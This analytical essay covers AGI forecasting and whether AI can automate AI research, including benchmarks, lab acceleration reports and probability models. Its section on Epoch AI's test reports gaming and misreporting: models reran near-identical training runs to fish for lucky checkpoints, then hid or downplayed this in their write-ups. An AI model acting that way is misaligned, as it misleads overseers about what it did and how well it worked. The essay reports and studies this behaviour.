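If ideas are missing, AI systems might be able to find them. A laboratory could try to build AGI by having today's best models do AI research until they discover whatever is lacking. People wouldn't need to know the missing idea in advance, and perhaps wouldn't need to understand it afterwards. Demski relies on this possibility when he says that AI only has to become good enough to speed up AI research. A laboratory might therefore already have every method it needs, even though nobody there could describe the final design.

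The indirect recipe could fail if AI lacks an ability that research requires. Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs get their concepts ready-made from text, and if he is right, they may struggle to invent an algorithm that forms new ones. But inventors can often build machines that do things they can't. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, could not play Go at its level. Similarly, a model that needed trillions of words to learn might discover a learning method that needs far fewer. Researchers also need good judgement about which approaches to pursue and when to give up on them, and it is less clear that current models have it.

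### Faster experiments and new ideas

AI can speed up familiar work, such as programming and running experiments, or it can supply ideas that people would not have had for years. Speeding up only part of the work has a limited effect. If a share *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, divided as in the first row of the table.

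| What AI speeds up | Programming | Waiting for experiments | Choosing what to try and interpreting results | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.0 |
| Programming, tenfold | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Programming, to no time at all | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Programming and judgement, both tenfold | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Even if every step except the experiments took no time, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. Researchers would adapt, for instance by choosing projects that need more programming and fewer experiments, so the speedup could be somewhat larger.

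A missing concept can limit the speedup much more. If it takes four years for someone to have the right idea and one year to develop it, making the development ten times faster shortens the total from 5 years to 4.1. Faster experiments would help more if they also led someone to the idea sooner, which is plausible because researchers often get ideas from surprising results.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder, the company said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions may include the ones that matter most. By Gundlach's figures, an AI system that made all the smaller improvements to language models up to 2023, but neither of the two large ones, would have contributed only 12% of the gains.

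### Giving agents a whole research project

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong older method to beat, but no internet access. They had to think of a new technique, program it, test it and keep improving it. Epoch then measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the older method the models had achieved.

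Sol achieved 15%, while Fable 5's technique failed to improve on the older method. Sol's technique made training much slower, and without correcting for that, its figure would be 35%. Sol seems to have got its gain by copying methods it already knew. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would look like progress. Fable 5 noted in its working that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the network. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

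Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which made the task easier, but they didn't fully solve it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. These models evidently had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

The results cover only one successful human invention, SDPO. Many human attempts at a new training method also fail, and most of those are never published, so a typical research team might not have matched SDPO either.

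In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a research task with no fixed measure of success. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPU time and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who had written the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

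The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed approaches that closely resembled those the human authors had taken. But they tested those approaches on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of their money unspent. Dozens of rounds of AI review never led to an acceptance, and the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

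The exact scores deserve little weight because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two projects are also a very small sample. Still, these agents failed more because they couldn't tell good evidence from bad or recognize when to start again than because they couldn't think of a direction.

Agents do much better when they have a definite number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list earlier experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as training small language models efficiently. They also explain why getting an AI-written paper past anonymous reviewers proves little. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results imply that a second committee would reject about half of what the first accepts. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

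An agent can choose the research question too. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports five runs in which a coding agent picked its own question and produced a finished paper, using only a laptop for the computations. AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is lower than that of a main conference. No human experts graded them. A person still had a large influence on the questions. In earlier runs, what the agent chose to study changed a lot when the one or two sentences that set the research area changed.

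### What the laboratories report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development from end to end, although AI was automating some parts. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

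The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs by itself.

Both statements could be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI could do much of the work while progress only keeps its old pace, and without AI progress would slow down. Faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either. For example, the four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November were variants that balanced speed and depth differently. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking several weeks after the report came out.

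The report is better evidence on whether progress has sped up because it addresses that question, whereas "a major factor" could mean almost anything. Neither source is disinterested, though. A finding of rapid acceleration could require Google to add safeguards, while investors like to hear that its models are improving quickly.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts none of the GPT-5.6 models at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document doesn't mention Sol's work on Luna. Having an AI system train a small model can save researchers a lot of time without requiring any new ideas.

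The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had probably been improving on well-specified tasks almost twice as fast as before. Its best estimate was a factor of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 up to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

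Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same document that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

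### How far could the acceleration go?

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The estimate starts from effective compute, which is computing power for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If the two contributed equally to past growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

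Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model treats them as equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Without more computing power for experiments, speeding up algorithmic progress two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with this, though such impressions are weak evidence.

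Cotra's formula and the one behind the ten-week example give similar results for a tenfold increase in labour (3.2 and 2.7), but very different results for a thousandfold increase (32 and 3.3). It is therefore hard to tell from present data whether the process will keep accelerating or will soon be limited by the time and computing power that experiments need. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

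METR's result is good evidence that AI helps improve existing kinds of models faster. It is weaker evidence that AI can find a missing concept, because METR mainly measured progress on tasks with clear answers. A laboratory could raise its scores on such tasks twice as fast and still make no progress on continual learning.

### From theorems to learning methods

The proofs of 2026 show that AI systems can find ideas that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Some of this ability will probably carry over to AI research, since designing a learning method is partly mathematics. The matrix multiplication result, for instance, implies an algorithm that is faster for very large matrices than any that people had found.

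The main reason for doubt is that testing a learning method takes more time and computation than checking a proof. A proof checker can establish definitively whether a completed proof is valid, whereas the result of a training run depends partly on luck. Suppose a new method raises a test score by one point on average, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points. Researchers would need about 32 runs each of the new and old methods for the expected gain to be twice its standard error. At 100 GPU-hours per run, that comes to 6,400 GPU-hours, more than double what Epoch gave each model for its entire project.

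Small experiments can also miss a method whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that improves efficiency by only 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. Davidson accepts that this scale dependence makes runaway software progress less likely, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably remeasure their progress often.

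The large amount of compute that experiments need also makes it harder to train models to be good researchers. If every practice attempt took 3,000 GPU-hours, as in Epoch's test, 10,000 attempts would take 30 million GPU-hours. The 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used for Astra could supply that in under two weeks, so a leading laboratory could do it, but 10,000 attempts is far fewer than a proof checker makes possible. The training would also reward the kind of fishing for good results that Epoch caught, unless the scoring allowed for luck.

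How much time and compute the experiments need depends on which idea is missing. Sample efficiency may need relatively little of either, because experiments with little data can be small. Vakde's small grid-puzzle model, for example, trains so quickly that an agent could try nearly 500 variations a month on a single graphics card. Learning a job over several months is much harder to study. Unless researchers find a short test that reliably predicts the outcome, each realistic trial will take months, no matter how many AI researchers work on the problem.

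## How can a forecast allow for an unknown number of missing ideas?

A forecaster can treat the number of missing ideas as an unknown and spread probability over it, even though nobody can say how long it will take to find an idea that hasn't been identified. Insurers do something similar when they price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn, but they have records of thousands of fires, while AI has had only a handful of major breakthroughs. People have proposed at least four ways to do the calculation, which give a chance of success within ten years of anywhere from about 3% to about 70% with plausible-looking inputs. Most of that spread comes from one or two numbers that the forecaster has to guess.

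### Counting the insights so far

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, compiled a list of major technical insights in the history of AI. It defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets machines do more without using more resources. According to Epoch AI's early 2023 review of forecasting models, the group turned the list into a forecast by taking the discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, and fitting a straight line to their running total since 1945. It assumed that insights would keep coming at that pace. Users of the model then supplied their own guess at the share of the necessary insights already found.

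If people have found n insights, which is a share f of the total, and find r more each year, then

years to go = n × (1 − f) / (f × r)

As a made-up example, say people have found 100 insights so far (n) and find one more each year (r). Someone who thinks this is half of what they need would forecast a wait of 100 years. The wait falls to 25 years if they guess 80%, 11 years if they guess 90%, and about 5 years if they guess 95%. The forecast date depends largely on this fraction (f). Historians of AI could argue about n and r, but they can't learn f from history.

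Users who didn't want to guess could choose a Pareto distribution, a curve with a very long tail. In its simplest form, there is a 50% chance that the full list is more than twice as long as the present one, and a 10% chance that it is more than ten times as long. With the round numbers above, the chance of completing the list within ten years is then 10/110, or 9%. Epoch reports even lower figures for the Median Group's model: 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. When Epoch's staff divided their confidence among five models, they gave this one 3% and a model based on computing power 50%.

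Epoch's main doubt was whether discoveries would continue at a steady rate. They could slow down if researchers have already made the easy ones, or speed up as more people and money enter the field. Counting insights is also a poor measure of progress because they differ so much in importance. In Gundlach's analysis, two changes produced most of the gains in training efficiency, yet a simple count treats the Transformer as one item among many.

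### Waiting for ideas that arrive at random

A forecaster can skip the full list and ask only how many ideas are still missing (k) and how many of that size people find per year on average (λ, or lambda). If ideas arrive at random and at a steady average rate, the wait for the last one follows an Erlang distribution, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic:

chance within t years = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

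Everything after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than k ideas arrive in time. If one idea arrives every five years on average, λt is 2 over ten years. For k = 3, the sum in brackets is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and e^(−2) is 0.135, so the chance that all three arrive within ten years is 1 − 0.68, or 32%.

Since nobody knows k, the forecaster gives each possible value a weight and adds up the weighted results. The weights in this table are only an illustration.

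| Ideas still missing (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having them all within ten years | 100% | 86% | 59% | 32% | 5% |
| Weight | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

The total is about 69%. The weight on k = 0, the possibility that the recipe is already complete, matters most over short periods. The next table varies that weight and keeps the others in proportion.

| Weight on k = 0 | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
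|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 32% | 56% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 60% |
| 30% | 40% | 52% | 69% |
| 50% | 57% | 66% | 78% |

Two people who disagree only about whether any ideas are missing can therefore disagree enormously about the chance of AGI within two years but only moderately about the chance within ten. The short-term figures are too high because the formula leaves out the time needed to build AGI after the last idea is found. If developers need two years to turn a complete set of ideas into a working system, the ten-year figure falls from 69% to 63%, and the two-year figure is little more than a guess about how fast they can build.

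In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen suggested starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions, but he didn't build one. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% in the 45 or so years after that. His median was around 2075, and he stressed that these were rough guesses. At one idea every five years, that median corresponds to about eleven missing ideas. But if he had been certain that the number was eleven, his chance of AGI within twelve years would have been about 1 in 23,000. His 3% to 10% makes sense only because he was very unsure of the number, and he wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take.

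The rate is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what counts as an idea. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists six landmarks in the development of modern LLMs since the 1950s, or about one every twelve years. At that rate, the 69% falls to 49%. In his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski counted changes of training method, which had been coming about once every two years. That rate raises the 69% to 93%. But smaller ideas come more often partly because they are smaller, and AGI would presumably require more of them. A forecaster who takes λ from a list of small ideas and k from a list of large ones will get a date that is much too early.

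Demski seems to have worried more about k. He expected only one or two more human-made changes of method before AI became a major help with research. If such changes came once every two years on average, the chance of two by the end of 2029 was about two in three. Yet during the debate he lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%, because he wasn't sure that one or two would be enough.

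The rate can also change. Benson-Tilsen proposed stretching the distribution according to how many people do original research on AI. If AI research assistants doubled the rate after five years, the 69% would rise to 80%. If investors lost patience and research shrank, the figure would fall below 69%.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that researchers find the missing ideas one after another. If three ideas are missing and each takes five years to find on average, the chance of having all three within ten years is 32% if researchers look for them in sequence, but 65% if a separate group works on each from the start. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum post, names six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. If each takes one idea to solve, at the same average pace, the chance of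 solving all six within ten years is 2% in sequence and 42% in parallel. The problems may also overlap. Data efficiency and generalization, for example, may be much the same problem. If two ideas would solve all six, the chance is 59% even in sequence. A list of missing abilities therefore doesn't give a value for k, because nobody knows how many ideas it would take to provide them.

### The age of the last breakthrough

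Alexander avoids estimating k in his essay by asking how new a paradigm AGI would need. He is answering people who say that LLMs can't become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. He accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument. He compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree, on which AGI might share a recent ancestor with today's chatbots or only a distant one. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. LeCun, for instance, objects to LLMs but not to deep learning.

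To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The reasoning is that today is probably not a special moment. If today is a random point between the last breakthrough and the next, the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It follows that, if the last breakthrough was *a* years ago,

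chance that the next comes within t years = t / (t + a)

The chance reaches 25% after *a*/3 years and 50% after *a* years. The table applies the formula to five of Alexander's landmarks as of 2026.

| Last breakthrough of the same size | Age (a) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
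| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 | 71% |
| Transformers and LLMs (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 38% |
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 | 59 | 14% |

Alexander puts the 50% point at nine years for an advance like the Transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning, and the 25% point at three and five years. These figures are correct apart from rounding. But someone who thinks AGI needs only another advance like the reasoning models, or that it needs one as basic as the multilayer network, would get a very different answer from the same formula.

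The formula can also be badly wrong at particular moments. In 1968, a year after the multilayer network, it would have given a 50% chance of another breakthrough within a year, but the next one on Alexander's list came 42 years later. In 2009, just before modern deep learning, it would have given only a 2% chance for the following year. These were the two worst moments to use it, and it would have done better in the middle of the gap. But people tend to ask when AGI will arrive during booms, and booms often follow breakthroughs, so today may not be a random moment. The next advance as large as the Transformer may also not be the one AGI needs. If there is only a 50% chance that it is, Alexander's 25% within three years becomes about 12%.

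He also makes the stronger claim that a new paradigm might not delay AGI at all. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. As long as LLMs keep improving with scale, laboratories have little reason to risk anything else. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try out existing proposals. Progress would then resume where it stopped, at the same rate. On this view, extrapolating from LLMs gives roughly the right date even if LLMs never become AGI.

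History gives this some support. AlexNet's basic design was over twenty years old when it won, so it can take decades before there is enough computing power to show a good idea's value. Laboratories also moved to reasoning models quickly once pretraining alone gave smaller gains. But Alexander assumes that one of the existing proposals is right, which means that k is zero and laboratories only have to find out which idea works. If nobody has had the idea yet, a stall could last until someone does, and investors might stop paying for the chips in the meantime.

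Whether progress would resume from the same level depends on the new method. Reasoning models were built from pretrained LLMs and kept the LLMs' knowledge. A system that learns from experience alone, as Sutton wants, would start at a much lower level.

Alexander's more modest conclusion is better supported. Even if AGI needs a new paradigm, a 25% chance of finding one within three to five years is far too high to ignore. But that leaves a 75% chance of a longer wait, so his calculation doesn't show that a delay is unlikely.

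### Starting from almost nothing

In a 2021 report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what someone isolated since 1956 should believe about when AGI will be built. Each year this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they have not yet built AGI. The method assumes that we know almost nothing about how AI works, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human.

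Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession and counted each year without AGI as a failed attempt. After 64 failures by 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. He thought this was far too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first attempt. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, a forecast about as rash as Herbert Simon's in 1957.

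Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, p. After n failures,

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (n + 1/p)

If p is 1/300, the chance after 64 failed years is 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. This simplifies to 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 4%.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 means that AGI has about an even chance of arriving in the first 300 years of trying. Davidson chose this value by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which give forecasts of 1% to 9%, and found it hard to justify anything above 1/50 or below 1/3,000. He acknowledged that the first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other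 input and that choosing it is highly subjective.

Davidson also tried counting trials by fixed percentage increases, instead of by years, in either the total work done by researchers or the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so he expected an unusually large number of such trials before 2036. His central figure rose from 4% to 8% when he used researchers' work and to 15% when he used computing power. His published estimate combines the three definitions, with some weight on the possibility that nobody will ever build AGI.

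| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The 4% in the worked example is therefore half his central estimate. The high figure also assumes that serious work on AGI probably began in 2000, which leaves fewer failures to explain.

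This method does not model missing ideas separately. But Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, and versions in which the achievements must come in order. Both make AGI less likely in the early decades. They hardly change the figure for 2036, because Davidson makes no assumption in them about how many of the achievements researchers had already managed by 2020.

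He found that, contrary to the usual lesson from AI's history, decades of failure are not strong evidence that AGI is far away, because a long run of failures is to be expected if the task takes a century or two. With p at 1/300, six more years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. A very low forecast from this method must therefore come mainly from a belief, held before anyone had tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

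The method's main limitation is that it leaves out what AI research has achieved, as Davidson acknowledges in his summary for Open Philanthropy, so the years from 2020 to 2026 count as six failures like any others. He meant the result as a starting point for people to update. From the end of 2026, the calendar-year version with p at 1/300 gives a chance of about 2.6% for the next ten years, or odds of 1 to 37. To reach even odds, someone would have to think that the achievements since 1956 were 37 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. That factor is large but not absurd, given the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026.

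### What evidence could tell the models apart?

Three of these methods are closely related. For a single definition of a trial, Davidson's formula simplifies to t/(t + a), the same as Alexander's, with *a* equal to n + 1/p − 1. The simplest Pareto version of the Median Group's model also has this form, with *a* equal to the number of past insights divided by the number found per year. Alexander uses 9 or 16 for *a*. In the Median Group example above, *a* is 100, and in Davidson's example it was 363 in 2020 and is 369 now. Choosing among the methods mostly means choosing *a*, although Alexander is predicting a new paradigm and the others are predicting AGI itself.

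Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have come close to Alexander's value without using his formula. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Those figures correspond to *a* values of about 9 and 7 years. In 2020, their median was 50 years away. In all three models, *a* grows with each year that passes without success, so none could have produced such a fall without a change to its inputs. The forecasters must have been responding mainly to what the systems could do, which these formulas don't include. They were also predicting something slightly different, since the Metaculus definition requires some robotic abilities and doesn't test for new scientific insights.

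Waiting to see whether AGI arrives is a slow way to choose between models. Suppose five more years pass without it. Davidson's example gave that outcome a 99% chance, while the Erlang mixture gave it 48%, if k = 0 would have led to AGI within the five years. The odds would therefore shift towards Davidson's example by a factor of only about two. If AGI did arrive within five years, the odds would shift towards the mixture by a factor of about 39, but too late for the forecast to be useful.

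Intermediate events would be more useful. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow path and a fast one, then looks for early signs of each. In its slow scenario, the simple scaling of data and model size that drove progress from 2018 to 2023 gradually stops working, though some progress continues.

A clear stall would be the best test of Alexander's stronger claim. If new ideas arrive at random, on average once every five years, the chance that one turns up within six months is only about 10%. So if laboratories got past the stall in a few months, that would be good evidence that the necessary ideas were already available. A stall of three or four years, despite plenty of money and computing power, would be evidence that they weren't.

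Researchers could gather evidence about k by publishing a list of missing abilities now, with a test for each, and later recording what closed each gap. If larger models trained by present methods learned to do an unfamiliar job over several months, forecasters should put much more weight on k = 0. If one new method improved continual learning, data efficiency and long-range planning together, that would suggest that the gaps share a few missing ideas. If each ability needed its own new method, k would be closer to the length of the list.

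The same record would give a better estimate of λ than the histories do, because people would have chosen the list before knowing which ideas succeeded. It would need to separate the effect of new ideas from that of scale, which researchers could do, for instance, by retraining an older design with the newer model's data and computing power. Laboratories could run that comparison today on their own models, but they have little commercial reason to publish the results.

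## How well have forecasts handled what their models left out?

The most influential forecast of the early 2020s expressed missing ideas as an amount of computing power rather than counting them. Ajeya Cotra wrote it in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. She gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100 to "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

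### Biological anchors

Scott Alexander explained Cotra's reasoning in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). It starts with the brain, which has about 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons). Each synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is roughly equivalent to one arithmetic operation, so the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Cotra allowed a machine ten times as many, assuming it would use them less efficiently.

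Training such a machine would take far more computing power than running it. Nobody knew how much more, so Cotra used six rough estimates, called anchors, and weighted them by plausibility.

| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human childhood (10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds) | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
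| Neural network that gets feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network that gets feedback only after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Neural network with as many parameters as the genome has | 10^33 | 10% |
| All the computation in the brains of all our animal ancestors | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of the six was right. In 2020, 10^33 operations would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. But Cotra expected the price of computing power to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the number of operations needed every two to three years. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. In the model, AI arrives when the largest training budget covers the cost of training it.

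This calculation treats missing ideas as a need for more compute. As Shulman suggests, researchers who knew nothing about intelligence could in principle rerun evolution, which would take roughly the amount of compute in the last row of the table. Every good idea reduces the amount needed. Cotra distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, but her trend for algorithms covered only the steady improvements.

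### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in 2021 with an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". His main example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when he expected computers to match his estimate of the brain's processing power. Computers reached that level in 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI by 2010.

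Yudkowsky thought Moravec had made a more basic mistake than leaving out the compute needed for training. He pointed out that the brain also runs on 20 watts, yet nobody infers that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. They presumably use computation differently too. Nobody knew how the brain uses computation, or how the first AGI would, so comparing the two couldn't produce a date.

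He also tested the idea that better algorithms only reduce the computing power needed for the same job. GPT-2 came out two years after the Transformer. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every two or three years, someone using only pre-Transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computing power. Gundlach's later experiments support him, as they put the older LSTM at about a 77-fold disadvantage even at 2017 levels of computing power.

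Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, answered with an experiment on chess programs. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of computing more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered much more for reaching the 1995 level of play. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the level of 2015, which required new algorithms. The amount of computing power a new idea saves therefore depends on how hard the task is.

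Yudkowsky expected unforeseen ideas to bring AGI sooner than Cotra forecast. He took seriously the objection that the missing idea might just as easily take decades to find, or need more computing power than today's methods do. But he thought current training resembled evolution's blind search, and that new methods would probably learn efficiently, more as a child does.

### What went wrong with the 2052 date

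Alexander returned to the subject in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, according to a review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but they left out the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, when algorithmic efficiency actually tripled each year. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured in logarithms.

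A simplified calculation shows how much one number mattered. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations, 10^10 times fewer than the 10^33 anchor. Expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, including a factor of 1.3 from algorithmic progress, implies that computing power alone was expected to grow about 2.8-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover the gap |
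|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (expected) | None | 2.8 | 22 |
| 2.8 (expected) | 1.3 (expected) | 3.6 | 18 |
| 2.8 (expected) | 3.0 (actual) | 8.4 | 11 |
| 3.6 (actual) | 3.0 (actual) | 10.7 | 10 |

The last row gives a date of about 2030, and Crox also got 2030 when he put the actual figures into Davidson's model. Cotra's own median was later than the second row suggests, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and gave some weight to much larger requirements.

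Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source had measured how much compute was needed to match AlexNet's 2012 result in image recognition, and found that the amount halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could work on that target directly. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and as with the chess programs, new methods save much more compute on hard tasks.

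Varying the model's inputs did not reveal the problem. In 2022 Alexander changed several at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. His changes partly cancelled out, because he assumed faster algorithmic progress but also slower declines in chip prices and smaller budgets. More fundamentally, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, found that the forecast was overconfident because the model treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values.

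Alexander concludes that most of the model was right and that one bad estimate made the predicted date wrong. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the outcome vindicates him, because estimating what AGI requires was the hard part, and averaging several guesses doesn't help if the method behind them is unsound. Independent errors tend to offset one another, so if five numbers are each typically wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five, not 32. But this doesn't correct for leaving something essential out of the calculation. His defenders also argue that reasoning models were the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times as much computing power in training as the last, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of its improvement came from reasoning longer before answering.

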